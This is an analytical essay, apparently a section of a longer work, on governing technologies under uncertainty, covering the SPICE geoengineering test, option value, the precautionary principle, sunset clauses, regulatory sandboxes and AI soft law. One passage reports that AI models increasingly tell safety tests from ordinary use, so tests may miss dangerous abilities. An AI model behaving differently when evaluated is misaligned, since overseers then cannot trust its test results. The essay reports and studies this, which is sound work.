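The council's delay became public on 29 September 2011. By then more than 50 organisations had signed a petition against the test, and accounts differ on how much the petition influenced the decision. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* places the decision after the petition. Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, wrote the next day in *Testbed delay* (2011) that the panel had recommended the delay and his team supported it. He later wrote in *DECC response to HOME* (2011) that the decision came before the campaigners' letter arrived. The June review had already asked for more public engagement, which supports Watson's version, although the protests are unlikely to have made anyone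 more willing to go ahead with the test.

In May 2012 the team cancelled the test. Watson (2012), in *Testbed news*, gave three reasons: no international agreement on such research existed, there was a patent application, and further delay would leave too little of the project for the data to be useful. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reports that a consultant, Peter Davidson, had applied for the patent with two of the Cambridge engineers before anyone proposed SPICE. Watson and many of his colleagues learned the details only a year into the project. Hugh Hunt, one of the engineers named on the patent, instead stressed the wait for the council's permission, telling the Science Media Centre that "we've had enough of waiting". Most of SPICE continued in the laboratory and on computers, and Hunt's group flew kites to study how wind affects a line.

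The review therefore seems to explain most of the postponement but only part of the cancellation. It delayed the flight until the measurements would no longer have been useful, and the patent then gave the team a separate reason to stop. None of the five criteria mentioned patents. Without the review, the balloon would probably have flown at about the time most of the team were learning of the patent application.

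It is hard to say whether stopping was the better result. The water was harmless, so the review prevented no physical harm, and it kept researchers from learning what the test could have shown. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* argues that scientists had largely taken the cost and feasibility of stratospheric geoengineering for granted until SPICE's engineers began to investigate them. John Shepherd, who had chaired a Royal Society report on geoengineering, doubted that the balloon system would work. If he was right, a failed test might have been more useful to the public debate than no test.

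The case for stopping the experiment is that people cared about more than the water. Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo (2013), in *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*, looked back on their own involvement and concluded that the purpose and context of research matter even when an experiment poses no direct risk. Macnaghten describes seven public discussion groups, which he dates to December 2012, after the cancellation. Participants doubted that research could stay separate from use, since nobody would know the technology's full effects until someone used it. Participants in other workshops were somewhat more favourable. *A Sociotechnical Framework for Governing Climate Engineering* reports their "reluctant acceptance" of the research and their call for international rules.

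The review was itself late. Macnaghten and Owen admitted in *Nature* in 2011 that the council should have had its framework ready before anyone conceived the project, and that nobody should have announced a test date until the team had met the criteria. SPICE did help shape the council's later policy, according to *The EPSRC’s Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*. But a funder can only hold back people who need its money. In 2022 the American entrepreneur Luke Iseman released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without seeking official approval, and then founded a company to release more.

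### Do imagined futures hide the present?

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that people can prepare for surprises without picturing the future. Firefighters, for example, rehearse for an aircraft hitting a nuclear power station because aircraft do crash. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he contrasts this with machines that read minds, which would depend on breakthroughs that nobody has made. By the time such machines were common, people's values would have changed along with their technology, so he thinks it would be paternalistic to judge the machines on their behalf. Worse, in his view, treating such a future as something to manage creates the same illusion of control that he sees in attempts to solve Collingridge's dilemma. He would rather present an imagined society as a proposal and ask whether people today would want it.

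He also argues that looking too hard at possible futures makes people miss what is already happening. His example is fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers who expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from. In another example, from nanotechnology, manufacturers were already whitening sweets with titanium dioxide, some of it in nano-sized particles, while the citizens' forum was discussing brain implants. The European Union banned the additive from food in 2022, after an ordinary safety review could not rule out damage to DNA. Neither example proves that scenarios caused the oversight, since people who never wrote a scenario missed these things too. But attention and money are limited, and the Arizona centre kept its theme on human enhancement when it dropped the one on environment, health and safety.

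Sergio Urueña, another philosopher, replies that Nordmann treats all anticipation as a weaker kind of prediction. A group can also use anticipation to explore several futures and see that none is fixed, or to examine who is promoting a company's vision and what it assumes. Nordmann recommends imagining alternatives and criticizing technological promises, so the two disagree partly about what to call these practices.

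Nordmann's worry applies more strongly to what practitioners do. In *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* (2023), Urueña examined 17 published exercises and found a strong tendency to explore a technology's impacts. Only five explicitly questioned its purposes, and in at least two of those the discussion was mainly about how to make the technology less troublesome, not whether to develop it. A citizen who joins such an exercise can help shape a technology that others have already decided to develop.

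### Strategic foresight

Governments have mostly taken up the foresight part of anticipatory governance, which they call strategic foresight. Officials write down the assumptions behind a policy, develop several scenarios in which some of those assumptions fail, and check whether the policy would still work. A transport department planning a motorway might test it against a future in which most people work from home and another in which driverless cars fill the roads. If the motorway makes sense only in the second, the department could build it in stages.

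Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, Singapore's government set up a Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009, and the European Commission has published foresight reports since 2020. The OECD promotes foresight to its member governments. Its 2025 toolkit has steps for officials, from questioning their assumptions to writing a plan, and includes 25 possible disruptions for 2030 to 2050. The toolkit does not evaluate whether foresight improves decisions. Using it requires less of a government than Guston's approach, because officials can complete the steps without involving the public or changing anything in a laboratory.

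The value of a pandemic exercise depends heavily on what happens afterwards. In 2016 British officials simulated a severe influenza pandemic and found that the country could not cope. The official inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had not acted enough on what its exercises revealed. In December 2019, South Korean disease specialists rehearsed their response to a family returning from China with an unknown pneumonia. One of them later told Reuters that the exercise had saved a lot of time in developing Covid-19 tests. The specialists were lucky in their choice of scenario. But they had also practised a task they would have to do themselves, whereas much of what Britain lacked required money and decisions from other people.

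### Better outcomes or changed minds?

The Korean account at least describes a better outcome, although it is a participant's judgement of a single event. The best statistical evidence comes from business. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum rated companies' foresight practices in 2008 and compared the companies' results in 2015. Those whose foresight matched their needs were about a third more profitable than average. But good managers may be better at both foresight and making money. A company might also profit from foresight by anticipating a regulation and lobbying against it, which would not narrow the gap between a technology and public control of it.

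The studies of the Arizona centre and SPICE recorded what people learned and felt, and sometimes what researchers did differently. They did not measure whether a technology became safer or more useful. Such changes may well come before better outcomes, but a scientist can also think harder about a decision without changing it.

A funder could test this more directly by assigning social scientists at random to 20 of 40 similar laboratories. Serious accidents would be too rare to show within a year whether the social scientists helped. If one laboratory in ten has such an accident each year, 20 laboratories would have about two, and halving the rate would prevent only one. The funder would need to count something more common, such as unsafe handling of chemicals, or follow the laboratories for many years.

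## When should society act before it knows the consequences?

Governments often have to decide whether to allow a technology before they know its effects. They can allow it, hold it back or allow limited use, and they may learn more later whichever they choose. Economists study the value of keeping the decision open. That value depends largely on how hard it would be to withdraw the technology, and on whether people can learn about its harms by waiting or only by using it.

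### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the decision to develop wild land. Development is hard to reverse, while leaving the land alone allows it to be developed later. If people may later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, waiting has an extra value, called option value (strictly, quasi-option value). The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result.

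Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. It also has a 20 per cent chance of causing harm of 70 in the second period, if people are still using it then.

| Situation | Adopt now | Wait one period | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw it or learn more | 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 70 = 6 | 0 | Adopt |
| Nobody can withdraw it, but the truth comes out after one period anyway | 6 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | Wait |
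| The truth comes out anyway, and withdrawal is free | 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 | 8 | Adopt |
| Only use reveals the harm | 6 without withdrawal, 18 with free withdrawal | 0 | Adopt |

If the government must choose now or never, it should adopt, because adopting is worth 6 and not adopting is worth 0. If it can wait but would learn nothing by doing so, waiting is also worth 0, because adopting in the second period would bring 10 − 14 = −4 on average and the government would do better not to adopt.

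If a government will learn anyway whether the technology is harmful, waiting means giving up the first 10 but adopting only if the technology proves harmless. The government then has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 10, an expected value of 8. Waiting is now the better choice, although the technology is no more dangerous than before.

If withdrawal is free, adopting is again the better choice. The government collects 10 in the first period and continues only if the technology is harmless, for an expected total of 18. If withdrawal costs *c*, the government pays it one time in five, so adopting is worth 18 − 0.2*c*. This is more than the 8 from waiting as long as *c* is below 50, which is five times the benefit of a whole period.

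When only use reveals the harm, a government that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. Adopting would still lose 4 on average, so it never adopts, and waiting is worth 0. The probability and size of the harm are the same in all four rows, so the results differ only because of reversibility and the source of learning.

Real evidence may also fail to arrive. If waiting has a probability *p* of revealing the truth, it is worth 8*p*, which exceeds 6 only when *p* is above 75 per cent. A government that delays an irreversible technology without paying for research may therefore lose the early benefits and learn nothing.

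The choice is rarely all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* notes that some standard conclusions change when people can develop something partially. Suppose that nobody can withdraw the technology and only use reveals whether it is harmful, but a trial at 5 per cent of full scale is enough to find out. The trial yields 0.5 in the first period. If the technology is harmless, with probability 0.8, full adoption follows and brings 10. If it is harmful, with probability 0.2, society is left with 5 per cent of a net loss of 60, or 3. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.9, which is better than adopting fully or refusing. But small, short trials easily miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

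### How slowly should an economy adopt?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that makes output grow faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors already using it can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to remove chatbots from classrooms even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

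In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. They start with a 20 per cent probability that one is coming and assume that, if so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 per cent after 40.

A sector should switch when

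this year's gain > μ × λ × η × (the lifetime loss from being stuck)

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. With their starting values, the three multiply to 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the gain has to exceed one two-hundredth of the lifetime loss. As μ falls, the required gain falls too. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up later. In their illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year.

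If the technology raises growth to 3.8 per cent, adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage from misusing a technology grows along with its productivity. With their discount rate of 4 per cent, a yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows by 2.6 per cent a year is worth about 71 today, compared with 500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster growth also means that delay forgoes a smaller share of the technology's total benefits, because most of them lie far in the future.

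The 60-year figure depends heavily on how close 3.8 per cent is to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the loss of 500 would shrink to about 83. The assumed damage is also very large, between one and five times an affected sector's output for as long as the sector is stuck. When Acemoglu and Lensman assume damage smaller than the sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead, although gradual adoption is still best.

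A more important assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that people learn at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this as a simplification, because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They accept that early adoption might teach people about the dangers, which would favour experiments in a few sectors, or might increase the dangers, which would favour more delay. If regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption could become the better policy.

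Private companies in the model adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage, and they may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might be among the first to use it. A uniform tax would slow every company without correcting that order. A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors would correct it, but officials would need to know which sectors those were.

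*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) assumes instead that people learn from experiments. It recommends that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a controlled trial, then use the results of any trial to approve or withdraw the product. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. Its solution is a cap on how far a company may expand a technology in each period, which the regulator raises as reassuring evidence comes in.

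The regulator can set the cap using only what it knows itself, even if the company knows more, because society is no worse off if the company uses its knowledge to go slower than the cap allows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that setting the cap this way gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows and however strongly its interests favour expansion. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, which is much easier for a few large factories than for software that anyone can copy.

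### The precautionary principle

Regulators seldom have a probability like 20 per cent to put into such a model. Supporters of the precautionary principle want a rule that works without a known probability.

Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. It holds that when damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The best argument for it is that certainty often comes only after the damage. The United States banned CFC spray cans in 1978, and would have done so much later if it had waited for someone to measure the loss of ozone. Few people reject the weak form, partly because it leaves open how much evidence is enough and what action to take.

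The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners endorsed it in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. A company profits from its product, knows the most about it and can pay for tests, so it seems fair to make the company show that the product is safe. The rule also gives companies a reason to look for harm. General Motors gained from knowing little about lead in street air, but if it had needed evidence of safety to sell the additive, it would have had a strong reason to find out.

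The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution. Keeping a drug off the market protects some patients from side effects but leaves others ill. Restricting nuclear power can mean burning more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, especially the risks of going without something new. The strong form also does badly in the last row of the table, where nobody can prove the technology safe without using it. A regulator who insisted on proof would refuse it forever and get 0, even if free withdrawal made adoption worth 18.

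In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel replies that a precaution has to pass the same test as the technology. If there is equally good evidence that a ban would cause equally serious harm, the principle does not support the ban. A government could therefore restrict a new food colouring that might damage DNA, because the worst result would be less colourful sweets, but it could not use the same reasoning to withhold a malaria drug, because people could die without it.

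Steel's reply removes the contradiction, but it leaves officials to compare the risks on both sides, which is much of what Sunstein wanted. The precautionary principle still affects who has to produce evidence and who bears the losses when there is none. How often precaution is wasted remains uncertain, because researchers who counted false alarms got very different results.

### Permissionless innovation

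Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) takes the opposite starting point. He wants governments to allow new technologies by default and rely on lawsuits, existing law, competition and people's ability to adapt to deal with problems as they appear. Anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance would have to show that it will do serious harm.

His best argument is that trial and error reveals uses, faults and remedies that no official could have discovered beforehand, and that a society that keeps practising it gets better at recovering from mistakes. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had made a similar case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Precaution also harms people who are hard to identify. Someone who dies because nobody developed a drug usually doesn't know it could have existed, whereas a patient injured by a drug can complain to a newspaper.

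In the table, always adopting is the right choice in three of the four rows, and in the other it loses only 2, the difference between 8 and 6. That loss depends on the size of the possible harm. If the harm were 200 instead of 70, irrevocable adoption would be worth 20 − 40 = −20 on average, and always adopting would be a very bad policy.

Thierer makes an exception for harm that is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. But dangerous technologies rarely meet all these conditions while they are new. In 1974, for example, the case against CFCs was still a hypothesis, so under a strict reading of the exception, governments would have had to wait.

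Fixing problems later also works better for some harms than for others. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing lines of research and finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance. Liability lets a company act on its own knowledge, since it expects to pay if it is wrong. But a company worth $1 billion can't pay for $10 billion of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent that damage. Liability can also discourage useful inventions. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting on medical implants fell by about 35 per cent when their suppliers risked being held liable.

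### Protective technologies first

A government that can neither predict a technology's effects nor stop it may still be able to change which technologies arrive before it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this strategy in 2002 as differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) gives the existing example of low-emission energy, which governments support so that it can replace fossil fuels sooner.

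In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies, such as carbon capture at a power station, change the risky technology itself. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, limit the damage without changing the risky technology, and substitutes make it unnecessary. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after ocean-crossing ships, and inventing vaccines first could have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas.

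One argument for this strategy is that bans have a poor record. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decision. Human reproductive cloning has been easy to restrict because there is little demand for it. American limits on the export of encryption in the 1990s largely failed because people could copy code across borders. If someone will eventually develop almost every important technology, as Bostrom conjectures, a ban mainly delays a technology, and the value of the delay depends on what people develop in the meantime.

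Even incomplete protection can be worth a lot. Suppose a safeguard in the earlier example cut the possible harm from 70 to 20. Irrevocable adoption would then be worth 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 16. If the best choice without the safeguard was to wait, which was worth 8, it would be worth paying up to the difference of 8 for the safeguard, as long as it was ready before the second period.

Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy requires people to anticipate effects and to influence when technologies arrive, but they judge that both are sometimes possible. People have predicted social effects poorly, though anticipating them is easier when the danger is already familiar. Officials can see that faster vaccine production would help without knowing which laboratory will cause the next epidemic. A wrong guess also does less harm than it would with a ban, because a government that funds an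 unnecessary defence loses the money but doesn't keep anyone from using a useful technology.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that relying on defence alone would require an effective defence against every weapon of mass destruction, and that some future technologies may be far easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. This is a strong objection to treating defensive technology as a complete solution, but it gives little reason not to fund vaccines.

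*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that speeding up all of science might help. In its simple model, the danger comes from small groups, which get access to new capabilities some years after large organisations do. If the delay is 20 years and science advances by 2 per cent a year, large organisations are ahead by a factor of 1.02²⁰, or about 1.5. At 3 per cent, they are ahead by a factor of about 1.8. Faster science therefore widens their lead over the small groups they defend against. But this advantage shrinks if AI gives small groups earlier access to new capabilities, and it disappears if their access is immediate. The model also leaves out the possibility that large organisations use their lead to attack.

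### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a similar problem in AI policy the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

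The dilemma resembles Collingridge's, but Bengio and colleagues add that early rules can become entrenched too. For example, some rules apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers later found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, so a threshold based on training may miss some capable systems.

Companies already hold some of the missing evidence. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how a model did in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Other evidence doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish safety tests from ordinary use, so tests before release may miss dangerous abilities. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points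 more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the originals on standard tests.

These findings complicate the case for simply slowing AI down. If some harms appear only when many people use a system, delay alone will not reveal them, contrary to what Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption assumes. Delay does help with questions researchers can answer in a laboratory, if they have access to the system and enough time to study it.

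Governments can also make rules to produce evidence. To address the dilemma, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and the reporting of harmful incidents. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that postponing such rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive, because governments would get that evidence through the rules.

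Many people who call for evidence-based policy could accept a duty to report incidents. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes an article by 17 authors who want strong evidence of risk before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. A reporting duty commits a government to much less than a ban does, and is easier to repeal. The remaining disagreement is about harms so large that the first incident report would come too late. For those, a government has to decide from theory, laboratory tests and near misses, and people who agree on that evidence may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

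## Can rules be written to change with technology?

A government that acts on incomplete evidence will sometimes be wrong. David Collingridge took this for granted, and his answer to his own dilemma was to prefer decisions with high corrigibility. Croy (1996) quotes Collingridge's definition in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. A decision is highly corrigible when people can discover a mistake soon and at little expense, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and correcting it is also quick and cheap.

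### Small units and small steps

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge advised keeping several technologies available and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. He wanted people to keep monitoring established technologies as well as new ones, and he thought governments should not entrench a favourite with subsidies or tax breaks. He also wanted to change technology in small steps, with the affected groups sharing power and each holding a veto. The veto could easily backfire, because an oil refiner could have used one to keep lead in petrol.

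Flexibility usually costs extra. Suppose a country expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity supply, and can build either one large power station for $1 billion or ten small ones for $130 million each. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost $300 million more. If the country needs only half as much, it can stop after five small stations and spend $350 million less than it would have on the large one. The small stations are cheaper on average only if the chance of demand being that low is above about 46 per cent.

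Croy objects that if early prediction is impossible, as Collingridge believed, nobody can make such an estimate early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars. Collingridge held that people can judge a system's flexibility without predicting what will happen to it. They can estimate how long a power station takes to build, but that doesn't settle whether the flexibility is worth $300 million. Croy's own conclusion, which is more modest and easier to defend, is that developers should include some corrigible options among those they pursue. He accepts that an urgent problem, such as the search for an AIDS treatment, can justify a less flexible approach.

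### Parson's proposals

Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* ends with proposals for handling poorly understood risks when waiting to learn more would be unsafe. Officials would study dangers that are still speculative, asking, for instance, how people might want to use a new capability. They would sometimes restrict research or particular uses early, knowing that some restrictions would prove unnecessary. They would therefore need the power to tighten, loosen or redirect controls as they learned more.

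He would also let technical bodies decide part of what a rule covers. He argues that researchers easily got around attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research because the legal definitions were clumsy or fixed.

Parson uses the example of gene-editing kits, which cost about $200 when he wrote. He sees only two broad choices once thousands of hobbyists can edit microbes at home: intervene earlier in research and innovation, or hope for the best. This leaves out some useful controls in between. For example, many companies that make DNA to order have screened their customers' requests since 2009.

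He admits that his plan would move power from elected bodies to experts and make regulators harder to hold accountable. Collingridge, who distrusted experts, would probably have disliked that.

### Four ways to build change into a law

A performance standard sets a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90 per cent by 1975, but did not specify the technology. Most new American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year. Lead ruins a converter, so the standard also helped drive leaded petrol off the market. The government later postponed the deadlines, and the full limits took effect only in 1980 and 1981.

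Such a standard also depends on a good test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test. On the road, some of the cars sold in the United States emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

Another method is to schedule reviews, as American law does every five years for air-quality limits. The Environmental Protection Agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it made the limit ten times stricter. By then an environmental group had sued and a court had set the agency a deadline. The five-year schedule had failed, but outsiders could force a decision because the reviews were a legal duty.

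A coming review can also be an excuse for delay. In 2010 the EPA proposed a stricter ozone limit. President Obama had the agency withdraw the plan in 2011, partly because the next review was due in 2013. The EPA tightened the limit in 2015.

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers. The National Security Agency used one of these powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, as the public learned in 2013. That power was due to expire in June 2015, so Congress had to vote, and it ended the bulk collection. But Congress had already renewed the power several times, and renewal can become a habit. A 1998 law banned new taxes on internet access for three years while a commission studied the subject. Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

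Finally, a legislature can delegate the power to change a law's lists, dates or numbers. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, has a similar arrangement. Its members can vote to tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds all of them about six months after they receive notice. They did this in 1992 to bring forward the end of CFC use in industrial countries. Adding a chemical takes longer, because each country must ratify the change. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in many products, and the United States ratified that agreement only in 2022.

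### Britain's financial sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on real customers under supervision, usually on a small scale and sometimes without all the normal rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority pioneered the idea in 2015. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

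Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that companies raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering the British sandbox and were 50 per cent more likely to raise any capital. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The 2020 working-paper version reports that companies benefited less if their chief executive had a background in financial law, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the Financial Conduct Authority's advice on the rules.

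Hellmann and colleagues found no such improvement. They compared 38 sandbox companies with 38 similar ones and found that the sandbox companies raised capital in 17 per cent of quarters and the others in 13 per cent. But the sandbox companies had raised capital in 20 per cent of quarters before they entered and did so in 16 per cent afterwards. This suggests that the FCA admitted companies that investors already liked. It accepted only 153 of 443 applications in the first six rounds (FCA, 2026). However, the sample is so small that the study could have missed a real benefit. Hellmann and colleagues also found that after a company entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry and more of them raised money.

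Neither study measured whether customers were safer or whether the FCA wrote better rules sooner. The Paypers' *FCA selects four firms to test stablecoins under sandbox programme* describes a more recent sandbox trial of stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a steady value), with testing due to begin in early 2026. The FCA planned to use the trial to assess its proposed rules, and could then correct them before they applied to the whole industry. The regulator also runs live tests of AI in financial services and expects to publish an evaluation in early 2027 (FCA, 2026).

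### Rules with a measured trigger

Legislators can also write a rule that takes effect when a measurement passes a set level. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is

6 × (parameters) × (tokens of training data)

where parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns and tokens are short pieces of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. Developers can work this out before training begins, long before anyone can test what the model does.

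The threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every year, then after three years a model trained with an eighth of the threshold amount will match one that once just reached it, yet the threshold won't cover the newer model. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more developers cross the threshold, so it can also cover models that are no longer exceptional. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member governments can object.

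A rule can set a threshold that moves with the technology. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the original version applied to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". If that frontier moves with every release, the commitments wouldn't cover a new model that only matches the leading one. A later version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under that wording, a company far behind its rivals would have to take precautions with a model that improved on its best, even if it was much weaker than theirs, while the leading company could release another model as powerful as its best without taking them.

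The AI company Anthropic tried to measure danger more directly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model had certain abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time longer studies finished, more powerful models were available. In such cases the company added the safeguards anyway, but because the risk was uncertain, it had only a weak argument for asking other companies or governments to act.

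### The case for soft law

Marchant defends soft law, meaning standards, codes, guidelines and voluntary commitments that set expectations but that no government enforces directly. In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019), he argues that AI affects too many industries and raises too many kinds of concern for any one agency to handle. Some concerns, such as job losses, may fall outside every agency's authority. Organisations can write or revise a code without the usual rulemaking procedure, and several can try different codes at once. A code can also apply across borders.

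He also thinks legislation can take a very long time to arrive. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls people insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, and says the United States still had no binding law specific to it. This slightly overstates the case, because the EPA adopted a reporting rule for nanoscale chemicals in 2017.

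Marchant calls soft law a second-best solution. He accepts that careful companies may comply while reckless ones ignore it, that much of it is vague, and that companies can use it to make a problem look solved. He proposes enforcing it indirectly. Leading journals, for example, publish stem-cell research only if the scientists show they followed agreed standards. Insurers can refuse cover to a company without a safety programme, and funders can attach conditions to grants.

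Fear of legislation can also lead an industry to regulate itself. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on strengthening soft-law programmes, gives the example of video game publishers, who created age ratings to keep the government from intervening.

### Do companies follow voluntary rules?

Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019. According to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, the public sector created 36 per cent of them, so soft law is much more than industry self-regulation. But only about 30 per cent of the programmes had any publicly mentioned way of enforcing or implementing them. Recommendations, strategies and statements of principle made up 79 per cent, while fewer than 3 per cent were certification or similar voluntary programmes.

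These figures describe only what the programmes promised. A programme may have an enforcement committee that never meets, or effective internal checks that it does not mention. About 90 per cent of the programmes dated from 2017 or later, so they were at most three years old when the collection ended.

Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence from each of the 16 companies that had signed. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a company's model, was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

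A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. The search covered only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and companies may have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. Some companies developed few models, and Apple had signed only that July. A high score doesn't prove that the commitments changed anything either, since a company might have taken the same steps without them. The White House had set up no way to check, which Wang and colleagues consider a serious flaw in the design.

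### When a company rewrites its own rules

Anthropic's policy was more specific than most soft law. The company had said it would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable, and people generally took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

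Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise was never absolute. A footnote in the older policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same abilities without equivalent protection. They also say the old thresholds gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one, because crossing it could require expensive safeguards or even a pause.

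Williams and Freund eventually judged that it was better to admit the limits than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish regular risk reports, though it still mostly assesses itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such commitments were worthless.

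Anthropic's policy was still useful. It led the company to develop filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and other companies adopted similar frameworks, which later influenced binding laws. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain on its own and dropped the promise that could have made it fall behind competitors. Stem-cell standards face less of this pressure because the leading journals also impose them on scientists' competitors.

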